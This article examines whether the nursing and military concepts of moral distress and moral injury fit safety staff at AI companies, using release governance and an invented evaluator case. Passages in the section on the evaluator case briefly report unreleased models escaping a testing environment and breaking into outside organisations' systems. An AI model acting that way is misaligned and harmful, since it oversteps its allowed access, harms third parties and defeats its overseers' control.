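# Moral distress and moral injury among AI safety staff

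## Safety staff at AI companies and two concepts from nursing and war

Moral distress and moral injury are two kinds of harm that people can suffer when their work conflicts with their conscience. Moral distress, a term from nursing ethics, occurs when a person judges an act to be morally required but something prevents them from doing it. Moral injury, a term from the psychiatry of war, is lasting psychological and social harm in people who did, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violated their deepest moral beliefs, or whose leaders betrayed them. Nobody has yet established whether either term fits people who work on safety at AI companies. There is little direct evidence about them, and most of what researchers know about these harms comes from nurses, doctors and veterans.

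Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at both companies feared their employers had built models too dangerous to release. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the gap between AI's power and human control of it was widening dangerously fast. Some employees leave over such fears, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. But fear of a model alone is neither moral distress nor moral injury, because an employee can think a model dangerous without having to act against that judgement. Whether safety staff have to do so depends on what their work involves and who decides when they disagree.

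### What safety staff do and who can overrule them

Safety staff are the people at an AI company whose job is to find, reduce or report the risks of its models. They include evaluators, alignment researchers, safeguards teams and policy staff.

Evaluators test a model before release for capabilities that could do serious damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company does this in three areas: biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a danger threshold. If the results leave doubt, experts probe the model by hand, or outside groups run studies such as laboratory trials. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out the most that a determined misuser could get out of it. Even then, OpenAI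 treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do, so evaluators can rarely prove that a model lacks a capability.

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two competent people can read the same test results and disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

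Alignment researchers try to make models follow human intentions reliably and to find out when the models fail to. Safeguards staff deal largely with use and misuse. According to OpenAI (2025), its teams of this kind write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models and how the models behave, act against violations, and share what they learn with the other safety teams. Policy staff work on the company's public commitments and its dealings with governments.

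Much of this work ends in a published document. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. A staff member may therefore have to write up a judgement that someone else made.

The person who decides is usually senior. At OpenAI, evaluation results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose members are appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release the model and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The board of directors may reverse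 leadership's decisions. These rules date from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for release. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback on it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. If the case for release relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report. At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, and a council of senior managers and directors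 of the parent company, Alphabet, works alongside it, according to Google (2026).

The companies give evaluators below that level some ways to object. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its own policy, and promises to protect the people who make them and to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework or about how the company carries it out. Such channels are more useful to an evaluator who can point to a broken rule than to one who accepts that the company followed its procedure but still thinks the decision was wrong. At Anthropic, the latter's objection may reach the board as part of the internal feedback, but the board does not have to act on it.

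Safety staff's findings sometimes change what AI companies do. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could break into many well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes it as the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level, which requires stronger safeguards. The company had already paused its largest planned training run of one kind in August, eWeek reported, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. It later halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns, a decision discussed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

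Their place in the organisation can change, however. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and argued that no single team now had an overall view of them. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI added that the leaders of this work all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. This partly answers Constantin's concern, though having one manager is different from having one team work on the question together.

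### Where the two concepts come from

Andrew Jameton, an American ethicist, introduced the concept of moral distress in 1984 to describe nurses who knew what they ought to do for a patient but were kept from doing it by the hospital's leadership, rules or lack of resources. The idea was meant to explain why a nurse could suffer morally without doubting the right course. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* (Acampora, Munch-Jurisic et al., 2026) lists the conditions that researchers later associated with moral distress, including understaffing, scarce resources and hierarchy. These are continuing features of a workplace and don't require a single dramatic event.

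Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated American veterans of the Vietnam War, introduced the concept of moral injury to psychiatry in the 1990s. As Acampora and colleagues recount, Shay compared his patients with Achilles in the *Iliad*, whose commander Agamemnon betrays him. The veterans had long-lasting troubles that existing accounts of post-traumatic stress did not fully explain. Shay traced these troubles to officers who had violated a shared sense of "what's right" by making capricious decisions, exposing soldiers to needless risk or failing to acknowledge their grief. In his account, this damaged a person's character and capacity for trust. Brett Litz and colleagues widened the concept in 2009 to include acts that soldiers had committed or witnessed themselves, and its use has since spread to health care, policing and humanitarian work.

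Both ideas were first used to describe people in an organisation who depended on others with more authority. Staff at AI companies are in a similar position, which is the main reason for testing whether the two terms fit them. This reason is weak on its own, because it applies equally to staff at a bank.

A new group can take readily to these terms, as doctors did. In a 2021 British Medical Association survey, more than three-quarters of doctors said that moral distress resonated with their experience at work, and more than half said the same of moral injury (von Ungern-Sternberg, Sommerfield and Becke-Jakob, 2026, *Moral injury in clinical and academic medicine*). Just under half had not met the terms before. The survey is good evidence that doctors recognise what the terms describe, but poor evidence of how many have a lasting injury, because agreeing that a term resonates is not an assessment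 of harm. A similar result among AI safety staff would need the same caution.

### Burnout and post-traumatic stress disorder

Two better-known conditions can look like moral distress or moral injury from outside. One is burnout, which is exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness after prolonged stress at work. It needs no moral cause, so an evaluator who works every weekend before a release can burn out even if she fully supports her company's decisions. A colleague who works short hours can still suffer moral distress over one decision. A person can also have both at once, in which case a holiday may relieve the exhaustion but not the moral distress.

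von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues draw the line in another place. They object that employers treat burnout as a weakness of the individual and offer mindfulness courses, whereas moral injury points to a fault in the system that the employer has to repair. The practical point is a fair one, since the choice of word can decide who has to change. But the contrast is too sharp. Their own list of typical causes of burnout includes excessive workload, understaffing and lack of support, and an employer controls all of those.

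Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis that requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by symptoms such as intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and a constant state of alarm. Moral injury centers on a moral violation rather than the danger central to PTSD, though a person can have both. A soldier who survives an ambush may develop PTSD without having done or seen anything he considers wrong, while a soldier who was never in danger may be unable to live with an order he carried out. An evaluator who reads test results at a desk will not normally meet the exposure requirement for PTSD, but a safeguards analyst whose job is to review violent material might.

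### An invented case: the evaluator and the release date

This case is invented. It combines features of the work that the four positions below treat differently.

An evaluator at an AI company tests a new model. Two weeks before the planned release, she finds that it can give a beginner real help towards making a known biological weapon. She asks for a delay so that colleagues can strengthen the safeguards and test them again. The company's leaders read her results, decide that the existing safeguards are good enough, and release the model on the planned date. She helps to write the public safety report, which gives her test results accurately but does not mention that she asked for a delay. She is free to resign but stays in her job. No harm has yet followed from the release.

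This story could happen without anyone breaking a rule. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, leaders may accept the risk that remains after safeguards, and the list of what the company publishes about a release does not include individual staff members' objections. The published rules do not show how often such cases occur.

The case describes only the exposure, meaning what happened to the evaluator. It leaves open the outcome, meaning how the exposure affected her. She may sleep badly for a year, decide after a week that her managers had a reasonable argument, or feel uneasy around each new release date but otherwise enjoy her work.

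### Four positions

There are four views of her case. On the first, she has moral distress if she thought the delay was morally required and suffers because the company's hierarchy prevented it. On the second, she has moral injury only if her part in the release, or the way her leaders treated her, does her lasting harm. On a third, broader view, any persistent distress counts if it arises when an experience threatens her beliefs about right and wrong, or her sense that she and her company are good, even if nobody blocked or betrayed her. Sceptics hold that she has the ordinary strain of a demanding job, or a working conscience, and that neither needs a special name.

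The two concepts may fit a safety employee at an AI company less well than they fit a nurse or a soldier. She can resign at any time, so she may not be under a constraint. The harm in her case is remote and may never happen, while the nurse and the soldier usually had a victim in front of them. Her leaders may have betrayed her, or they may have made a decision that was theirs to make. Questionnaires could help settle what she is suffering from, but they were written largely for hospitals and armies, so even a high score would leave room for argument about what it had measured.

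## Moral distress as the inability to do what one judges right

Most research on moral distress still starts from Jameton's 1984 definition, under which moral distress arises when a person "knows the right thing to do" but institutional constraints make it "nearly impossible" to do it. A nurse therefore experiences moral distress only if she has judged that a particular act is right and faces an institutional obstacle to doing it.

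### Why Jameton kept distress apart from doubt

Jameton (2017), in *What Moral Distress in Nursing History Could Suggest*, recalled that the idea of moral distress came from stories his students told in class. Some were senior nurses, and a few regretted the painful procedures they had been required to perform on patients they believed could not be cured. A common example was suctioning the airways of patients who had been on respirators for weeks and would not live to leave hospital. Ethics textbooks of the time focused on abstract moral theory, and Jameton wanted to address the emotional side of moral problems as well.

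He therefore distinguished moral distress from two other conditions. In moral uncertainty, a person is unsure which principles or values apply, or even what the moral problem is. In a moral dilemma, two or more clear principles apply but support incompatible actions.

Epstein and Delgado, in *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress*, give two cases that illustrate the difference between a moral dilemma and moral distress. In the first, a 92-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease can no longer swallow properly. His children want a feeding tube, while the staff think that a tube would distress him and that he should have comfort care. This is a dilemma because both courses are defensible. In the second, an 82-year-old man with dementia kicks and punches the people who look after him, and three of them have needed emergency treatment. The nurses have moral distress because they are confident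 that he should have some sedation but cannot provide it. His wife refuses it, and the doctors, who see him only briefly, don't grasp how bad the problem is.

Further discussion of ethical principles might help in the feeding tube case, but it would do little for the nurses in the second case, who need somebody with authority to listen to them. However, a nurse who was certain that the feeding tube was wrong and had to insert it anyway would also have moral distress. Epstein and Delgado accept this and treat moral distress as belonging to the individual, not the situation, so one evaluator could be morally distressed by a release while another on the same team is not.

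*The Standard Account of Moral Distress and Why We Should Keep It* (McCarthy and Monteverde, 2018) offers the best defence of a narrow definition. McCarthy and Monteverde distinguish constrained moral agency, in which a person believes something is right but feels unable to act on it, from challenged moral agency, in which a person is unsure or torn about what is right. They argue that if researchers use one name for both, they will stop examining the institutions that constrain people. They also argue that the two call for different remedies. The second argument is stronger, because a company that mistakes an overruled evaluator for an undecided one will offer her a discussion when she wants the decision reviewed.

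### Obstacles inside the person

Later authors added internal obstacles. The nursing researcher Judith Wilkinson listed the need for approval, self-doubt, being trained to follow orders and feelings of powerlessness. Epstein and Delgado added fear of losing one's job and anxiety about causing conflict. The institutional constraints they listed include power imbalances, poor communication, pressure to cut costs and fear of legal action.

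Real accounts often mix internal and external constraints. McCarthy and Monteverde quote a composite account, drawn from Wilkinson's early research, of a nurse who complained to her superiors and to the doctor, but nothing changed. She could not easily quit because jobs were scarce. She also wondered whether she had lacked the courage to refuse. Fear of dismissal is hard to classify as either internal or external, because the employee feels it but it comes from the employer's power to dismiss her.

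Hamric's *A Case Study of Moral Distress* also includes cases in which someone acts on a moral judgement but the attempt fails. This matters for safety staff because many of them have a formal right to object but no authority to make the decision.

The institutional obstacles are well documented in health care. *Triggers and factors associated with moral distress and moral injury* (Beadle, Walecka and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 49 interview-based and similar studies of health and social care workers and found that hierarchy, regulations, workload, culture and lack of resources all contributed. *Registered Nurses’ Moral Distress and Coping Strategies in Adult Tertiary Care* identifies nurses' exclusion from ethical decisions as another factor.

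The closest evidence from the AI industry is about responsible-AI practitioners, who work on issues such as bias and explainability and are not necessarily safety staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports frustration across many studies over a lack of time, staff and support, and a fear that the work will become box-ticking. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), several interviewees described "ethical fatigue" in workplaces that put speed of delivery first. Overwork alone can cause frustration and fatigue, so these findings are better evidence that practitioners face obstacles than that they experience moral distress.

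### Distress that lasts and builds up

In 1993 Jameton divided moral distress into two stages. Initial distress is the frustration, anger and anxiety people feel when they face an institutional obstacle or a conflict with others over values. Reactive distress is what they feel when they do not act on their initial distress. An evaluator might be angry when her managers refuse a delay, and months later be troubled that she didn't take the matter further.

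Later writers call what lingers after moral distress "moral residue". Epstein and Delgado take the idea from George Webster and Françoise Baylis, who described it as what people carry with them from times when they seriously compromised themselves or allowed others to compromise them.

Epstein and Hamric's model, the crescendo effect, describes how residue accumulates. Distress rises during an episode as the person's warnings go unheeded. When the episode ends, because the patient dies or moves elsewhere, distress falls sharply but not to zero. The next episode starts from this higher level and reminds the person that they were powerless before. Epstein and Delgado describe the resulting feeling as "here we go again", a response more to the repetition than to the new patient. In the model, the person may eventually become numb to moral problems, object more forcefully, or burn out and perhaps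 leave.

The evidence for this build-up is weaker than the model's popularity might suggest. Two studies found that more experienced nurses had more moral distress, but another did not. *Moral distress and turnover intention in deceased donor organ procurement teams* found a correlation of 0.52 between distress and intention to leave among teams in Serbia, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Participants answered questions at only one point in time, so the study cannot show distress rising from one episode to the next. Beadle and colleagues note the lack of studies that follow the same people over time.

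Long exposure does not always lead to moral distress. *What is “moral distress” in nursing?* (Morley, 2018) discusses interviews with 19 critical care nurses who averaged 17 years' experience in the field. Moral distress did not emerge as a theme, even though the nurses cared for dying patients. The group was not typical, because the researchers had chosen nurses who considered themselves skilled and comfortable in this work. But these nurses also saw themselves as an integral part of decisions, which is what one would expect of people with little distress under the constraint view.

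Safety staff could face the same kind of repetition, since AI companies release models often and each release can raise the same argument about how much time to allow for testing. Nobody has measured whether moral residue builds up in these staff.

### "I must" and "I can't"

Brown and Solbakk (2026), in *Moral distress*, sorted 58 papers by the kind of constraint each emphasises in its account of moral distress. They judged that 25 treat institutional constraints as essential, 19 add internal constraints, and 14 use broader definitions that require neither. Brown and Solbakk chose the papers by a loose method and do not claim to have found them all, so the counts are not a reliable measure of support for each definition.

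They think all three groups miss something. In their account, moral distress is the anguished or panicked experience of feeling a moral "I must" and an "I can't" at once. They compare it to being underwater and unable to take the breath one needs. The "I must" is stronger than a preference, so an evaluator who thinks another week of testing would be good, but not obligatory, does not have it.

Moral distress does not require anger at whoever is preventing a person from doing what she judges right. Brown and Solbakk imagine a nurse telling colleagues in other predicaments that at least she has someone to blame. Her remark makes sense only if they all share an experience that doesn't itself include blame. An evaluator could therefore have moral distress without thinking her managers had behaved badly.

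Brown and Solbakk also change Jameton's "knows" to "takes to be right". A person cannot know something false, so Jameton's wording implies that the nurse's judgement is correct. That suited his purpose of describing a moral problem in hospitals, since a rule that stops a nurse from doing the wrong thing is not a moral problem. But a mistaken conviction feels the same as a correct one, and under the new wording an evaluator can be morally distressed even when their judgement is wrong. The change also meets an objection from Megan-Jane Johnstone and Alison Hutchinson, who complained that the usual definition takes the rightness of nurses' judgements for granted.

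They also add human constraints, which come from the limits of being human rather than from a flaw in the person or the institution. In one example, a psychiatrist persuades a reluctant patient to take a drug for depression, and two weeks later she kills herself with an overdose of it. The psychiatrist did what the evidence supported, but he may still feel that he must prevent a death that has already happened, and no reform would make that possible.

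Brown and Solbakk use this third category to bring dilemmas and some kinds of uncertainty back into moral distress, because they think a competing duty or a lack of knowledge can also be felt as an "I can't". McCarthy and Monteverde would object that this erases the boundary that made Jameton's idea useful. The boundary would almost vanish in AI safety, because evaluators can rarely prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anyone who felt bound to make sure that a model was safe would face a human constraint at every release, however well the company behaved.

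### Distress as a sign that the institution has failed

Brown and Solbakk (2026), in *The moral significance of moral distress*, read Jameton as saying that moral distress mattered because it pointed to a moral failure in the hospital. They praise him for treating distress as a moral matter. Of the 67 papers they reviewed, 39 judged distress mainly by its bad effects, such as burnout and resignations. An employer who took that approach might be satisfied once staff felt better, even if nothing else had changed.

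*Moral Distress as Subordination by Design* (Ramsay, McBain‐Rigg and Hartin, 2026) takes this worry further by describing "moral containment", in which an organisation gives staff approved places to express an ethical concern, such as wellbeing schemes and debriefings, without addressing its cause. The argument is theoretical and concerns nursing, but it is easy to imagine an AI company offering counselling to an overruled evaluator and considering the matter closed.

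Brown and Solbakk find Jameton's reading too narrow, because some distress has no institutional cause. They ask whether the distress fits the situation, which depends on whether the act was required and whether the obstacle was real. Nurses may overestimate the risk of speaking up, for example. By this standard, one evaluator's distress is a reason to examine a release decision but does not prove that the decision was wrong.

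### The constraint view applied to the evaluator

The hypothetical evaluator has moral distress only if she believed that releasing the model without stronger safeguards would be wrong, because the definition requires a moral judgement. If she merely thought the delay her leaders refused would have been wise, she had an ordinary disagreement at work.

The obstacle is institutional. She could test the model and ask for more time, but only her leaders could change the date. Her case still counts as moral distress even though she spoke up, because Hamric's account includes failed attempts to act. If she did not go to the board because she feared for her career, she also had an internal constraint. Whether her freedom to resign cancels these constraints is a separate dispute.

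Her work on the public safety report may be a second episode. If she believed that readers ought to know about her request, and the company's publication rules kept it out, she was again prevented from doing what she judged right. If she thought the omission was reasonable, only the release could be an episode of moral distress.

She must also be distressed. If her leaders' refusal didn't trouble her, she was exposed to a possible cause of moral distress but did not experience it. Anger when they refused would be initial distress, and regret months later at not having done more would be reactive distress. If her distress returned more strongly at the next release date, that would match the crescendo model.

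Something close to the first half of her story has happened. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees warned top executives months before the company's models escaped a testing environment and attacked other organisations. The executives told them that tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) adds that the employees emailed their concern that the newest models were not being properly monitored during testing. They made a judgement and met an obstacle, which is evidence that they were exposed to the conditions for moral distress but leaves open whether either of them suffered it.

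### Staff who are unsure how large the risk is

The constraint view is hardest to apply when people are unsure what is right. Safety staff often don't know how likely a model is to cause serious harm, and may change their minds as results come in. If moral distress requires knowing the right thing to do, many of them would seem to count as uncertain rather than morally distressed.

This objection partly confuses moral uncertainty with doubt about facts. Jameton's moral uncertainty is doubt about which values apply or what the moral problem is, while the evaluator knows that helping someone to build a biological weapon is bad. But doubt about facts can still make her unsure what should be done. A delay may be unnecessary if the safeguards will almost certainly hold and obligatory if they will probably fail, so an evaluator who cannot tell which is true may be unable to say whether the delay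 was required.

A person unsure of the risk can still be sure that a promised test should be run. Suppose a company has promised to retest its safeguards before release, and managers cancel the retest to meet the release date. The evaluator doesn't need to know what the test would have found to judge firmly that it should be run. Her uncertainty is a reason to run it, and so is the company's promise. The managers' decision prevents her from acting on that judgement. The complaint of the two OpenAI employees was similar in form, since one can be sure that a model needs proper monitoring without knowing what it will do.

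This reply does not cover everyone. The evaluator in the hypothetical case can be sure that her finding called for another test, but she cannot point to a broken promise because the company did not cancel any test it had promised. Company promises can also be too vague to settle the matter, such as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

Brown and Solbakk's phrase "takes to be right" helps with some of the remaining cases, because a person can hold a moral conviction and still doubt it. The nurse in Wilkinson's composite account asked herself "What if I'm wrong?", and McCarthy and Monteverde still present her as an example of moral distress. One study in Vinckers and Landeweer's review found that nurses' distress depended partly on how certain they were of the right action. In *At the edge of viability*, a study of doctors who treat newborn babies in Türkiye, one doctor described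 continuing treatment that no longer made sense. The doctor said "we can't stop" because stopping would create another kind of responsibility.

If moral distress required certainty, two evaluators at an AI company might read the same results, object to the same release and be equally troubled by it, yet only the more confident one would count as morally distressed. It would be odd to exclude the other because she took the limits of her evidence seriously. Requiring only a sincere conviction, even one held with doubts, avoids this.

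The constraint view still excludes the evaluator who hasn't decided what is right. The employees who told Mills that their companies' unreleased models were too dangerous had made a judgment, but a colleague may lie awake because she cannot decide whether they are right. On the constraint view, she has moral uncertainty rather than moral distress. Better evidence or a frank discussion with colleagues would help her more than the power to stop a release, since she is not sure she would use it.

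## Moral injury as the lasting effect of wrongdoing or betrayal

An evaluator can feel moral distress the same afternoon her managers refuse a delay. Moral injury takes longer to recognise because the term refers to lasting harm. Two accounts have shaped the research, and they differ mainly over who did the wrong. Jonathan Shay attributes it to a leader, while Brett Litz and his colleagues, writing in 2009, attributed it mainly to the injured person.

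### Betrayal by a leader

Shay (2014), in *Moral Injury*, counts only cases in which a leader with legitimate authority betrays "what's right" when much is at stake. This excludes a stranger's cruelty, however serious, and an officer's unfairness over something trivial.

Shay again uses the *Iliad* as his model. Agamemnon, in front of the troops, takes Achilles' prize of honour, the captive woman Briseis. Shay denies that this was a private quarrel. In his view, people constantly watch whether those with power over them deserve trust, so one betrayal can damage many people besides its target.

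A person who loses trust in others after a betrayal comes to expect that they will harm, exploit or humiliate him. He may then attack first, withdraw as Achilles did, or hide behind lies and false identities as Odysseus did. His ideals, ambitions and attachments shrink. Shay therefore rejects the old belief that a good character formed in childhood can survive anything.

Shay also values his definition because armies can act on it, by making sure that leaders are competent, ethical and properly supported. This is a good reason to study betrayal, but it doesn't show that betrayal does more damage than a person's own wrongdoing. Shay himself calls the kind of moral injury that Litz describes "equally devastating".

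### A person's own part in wrongdoing

*Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes a potentially morally injurious event from its lasting effect, moral injury. In such an event, a person commits, fails to prevent, witnesses or learns about an act that violates deeply held moral beliefs. The effect may be psychological, biological, spiritual, behavioural and social. The event is called "potentially" injurious because most soldiers can absorb most of what they do and see in war, with help from their training, their comrades and the people at home.

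Although this wording includes witnesses, Litz (2025) acknowledged in *Moral injury* that the 2009 framework covered only the effects of a person's own transgressions. It largely left out people whom others had wronged.

Shay gives a case that fits the 2009 account but not his own. A Marine sniper at Fallujah found the enemy sniper who had been shooting members of the unit he was supporting. Through his scope, he saw that the man had a baby strapped to his chest. The Marine believed the rules of engagement allowed the shot and his duty required it. He fired and saw the bullet land. No leader had betrayed him, but Shay expects him to live with the memory for the rest of his life.

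In another of Shay's examples, a Marine obeys an order to leave a wounded friend behind. Both accounts could apply here, since a leader gave the order and the Marine carried it out.

### From transgression to self-condemnation

Litz and colleagues proposed a sequence of steps from the act to moral injury. First, an event severely and abruptly contradicts a person's beliefs about right conduct. The person may see the contradiction at once or only later, perhaps after leaving the army and its way of looking at things. They then have to reconcile what they did with their belief that they are a decent person. Litz and colleagues call this conflict "dissonance".

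The next step depends on how he explains the act to himself. If he blames the pressures of one situation that is now over, he can more easily accept what happened and still think well of himself. He may instead blame a permanent flaw in his character that affects everything he does.

These explanations lead to different emotions. Guilt concerns a particular act and often moves people to make amends, while shame concerns the whole self and makes people want to hide. Litz and colleagues therefore expected shame to be more harmful.

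A person who hides avoids blame but misses the chance to find out that his family, friends or fellow soldiers would still accept him. Over time he becomes more certain that he is unforgivable. Unwanted memories of the act return, he avoids whatever brings them back, and he withdraws further. The injury lasts because each step makes the next more likely and he never forgives himself.

Several later studies of veterans fit parts of this sequence. *Moral Injury and Suicide Ideation Among Combat Veterans* (Levi-Belz, Zerach and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 336 Israeli veterans and found that shame statistically accounted for at least part of the link between their own transgressions and suicidal thoughts. *Moral injury and suicide ideation among combat veterans* (Levi-Belz, 2023) studied 190 other veterans and found a stronger link in those who rarely told other people about their distress, as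 one would expect if concealment does harm. In *Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat* (2018), a study of American veterans, shame explained some of the association between combat and symptoms of PTSD and depression, but guilt did not.

These results cannot establish the order of the steps because both Israeli surveys questioned veterans at a single point in time. Depression may have come first, leading veterans to judge their past more harshly and avoid company. Litz similarly notes that current symptoms can change how people report past events.

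### Anger and lost trust after betrayal

Someone whose leader betrayed her may have nothing to forgive herself for, so the 2009 sequence does not explain her suffering. In *Moral Injury*, Litz and Walker (2025) tried to explain such cases with a theory about groups, in which people depend on other members to treat them as they wish to be treated. Someone who violates this expectation feels shame and fears rejection, while someone who suffers or witnesses the violation feels anger and disgust, blames those responsible, and may lose faith in people generally.

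Litz and Walker describe two forms of moral injury, one related to shame (typically "I blame myself") and the other to violated trust (typically "I lost trust in others"). The distinction came from about 150 interviews in which service members and veterans in five countries described their worst morally injurious experience. The two forms overlap, especially when a person took part in a wrong that a leader had ordered.

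Researchers still disagree about whether moral injury keeps the body in a state of alarm. Litz and colleagues found in 2009 that exposure to atrocities was associated with intrusive memories and avoidance, but not with the constant alarm common in PTSD. Shay, however, observed that when leaders betray people, the body reacts as if to a physical attack and stays ready for danger. Both may be right, since most of the atrocity studies concerned acts that soldiers had committed or witnessed, while Shay was describing betrayal.

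Litz and Walker's revised definition of moral injury also requires that the changes in a person's beliefs, emotions, relationships or sense of purpose significantly impair her daily life. They call the less severe condition "moral distress". Their definition of moral distress, unlike Jameton's, does not require a constraint on the person's actions.

### The consensus definition

Carey and Hodgson later combined the accounts of Shay and Litz, defining moral injury as a "trauma related syndrome" that follows "grievous moral transgressions, or violations" of a person's deeply held moral beliefs or ethical standards. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025) quotes their definition in full.

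Moral injury has been defined as having two possible causes, which can occur together. The first is involvement in "inhumane acts which result in the pain, suffering or death of others", whether the person committed them, did not stop them, saw them or heard about them later. The acts must also deeply challenge the moral integrity of a person, an organisation or a community. The second is feeling "utter betrayal of what is right" because of trusted people who hold legitimate authority.

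The core symptoms are shame, guilt, loss of trust, and a spiritual or existential conflict, such as a loss of meaning in life. Depression, anxiety, anger, reliving the conflict, trouble with other people and self-harm are secondary symptoms, which the core ones help to cause.

This is a demanding definition, especially for office work:

- **"Inhumane acts"** excludes most bad business decisions, and the phrase "which result in" suggests that somebody must already have suffered.
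- **"Grievous"** excludes minor compromises, and it is unclear whether many of them together would qualify.
- **"Trauma related syndrome"** calls for a recognisable group of symptoms, so a strong and lasting sense of having done wrong may not be enough.
- **"Utter betrayal"** excludes ordinary disappointment with a manager.

VanderWeele and colleagues prefer a broader definition and think the condition about authority is too strict. A stranger who rapes someone is not a trusted person in authority, yet the victim may never regain their belief in the goodness of other people. This is a sound objection to any definition meant to cover all victims, but it matters less for employees, whose complaints are usually about people with authority over them.

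Borges, Farnsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance and commitment therapy for moral injury*, object to the word "syndrome" because it treats painful moral emotions as a malfunction. In their view, the injury is what people do to escape the pain, such as cutting themselves off from others. They keep the withdrawal in Litz's sequence but drop the assumption that guilt or shame is itself a symptom.

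### Whether exposure leads to later symptoms

People who report morally injurious events also tend to report more symptoms. Litz and colleagues cite an older study by MacNair in which Vietnam veterans who had killed but seen only light combat had more PTSD symptoms than those who had seen heavy combat without killing, a pattern that danger alone would not produce.

The association extends to health workers. In *Moral injury and mental health in healthcare workers* (2024), a national survey of staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, those at risk of moral injury were about twice as likely as their colleagues to screen positive for PTSD or depression, and 3.2 times as likely to screen positive for persistent burnout. These figures are not adjusted for other differences between the groups, such as workload.

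There is much less evidence that exposure precedes symptoms. Litz and Walker found 86 studies focused on moral injury or the events that may cause it, but judged only 14 sound enough to rely on, through a process they admit was subjective. Nine of the 14 concerned veterans, three concerned refugees, one concerned health workers and one concerned former prisoners. None could measure the symptoms of moral injury itself, so the researchers had to use measures of related problems such as PTSD and guilt.

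One of the 14 studies, by Levi-Belz and colleagues, covered five years. Veterans who reported more morally injurious events had more severe guilt and a higher risk of suicide during that time, particularly if they struggled to forgive themselves or felt cut off from other people. Litz and Walker treat the result as promising but want other researchers to repeat it.

Even studies that follow people over time can leave the order of events unclear. *Moral Injury and Pre-Deployment Personality Factors as Contributors to Psychiatric Symptomatology* (Levi-Belz and Zerach, 2023) followed 335 Israeli combatants from a year before they enlisted, but asked about both morally injurious events and symptoms in the final round, after deployment. The study could account for the soldiers' earlier personalities, but could not show that the events came before the symptoms.

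*Psychiatric outcomes in the first two years after the October 7 attacks* (2026), a study of the Israeli public, has much the same limit. Researchers questioned 908 adults before the attacks and 710 of them afterwards. Those who felt betrayed after the attacks were more likely to have probable PTSD or depression. But participants were questioned only once after the attacks, so their symptoms could have made the government's failures feel more like betrayal.

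Some evidence suggests that the harm persists. *Research Gaps and Recommendations to Guide Research on Assessment, Prevention, and Treatment* (2022) describes a study of health workers in which other mental health symptoms declined over several months but rates of moral injury did not. If other researchers find the same, that would be good reason to think that moral injury is distinct from general distress.

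In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* (2025), 504 Swedish veterans, or 26% of the sample, reported a morally challenging situation during deployment, but only eight of them scored above the cut-off for moral injury. *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder* (2024), which pooled results from many studies, puts 45% of health professionals at a clinical level on a different scale. Health workers may well suffer more than Swedish veterans, but the choice of scale probably explains part of such a large gap.

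In the same analysis, 46% of staff across occupations had experienced betrayal at work, and betrayal was less common in the armed forces than in health care or education. Shay developed his definition from soldiers' stories, but it may apply more often to civilian workers.

### Betrayal and one's own acts compared

If moral injury has two forms, they should have different effects, and several of the studies that Litz and Walker trusted suggest that they do. In one, veterans' own transgressions were associated with more guilt, self-blame, sadness and intrusive memories than other kinds of events were. In another, people who had been wronged by others had poorer social functioning, while people who had done wrong themselves took less part in social life over time. The wrongdoers' withdrawal fits the idea that shame makes people hide.

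Dale and colleagues followed 265 American health professionals in *The Association of Moral Injury and Healthcare Clinicians' Wellbeing* (2023). Those who felt they had violated their own values had more depression, anxiety and PTSD symptoms, and such violations had the strongest link with burnout over time. Other people's violations were linked only with depression.

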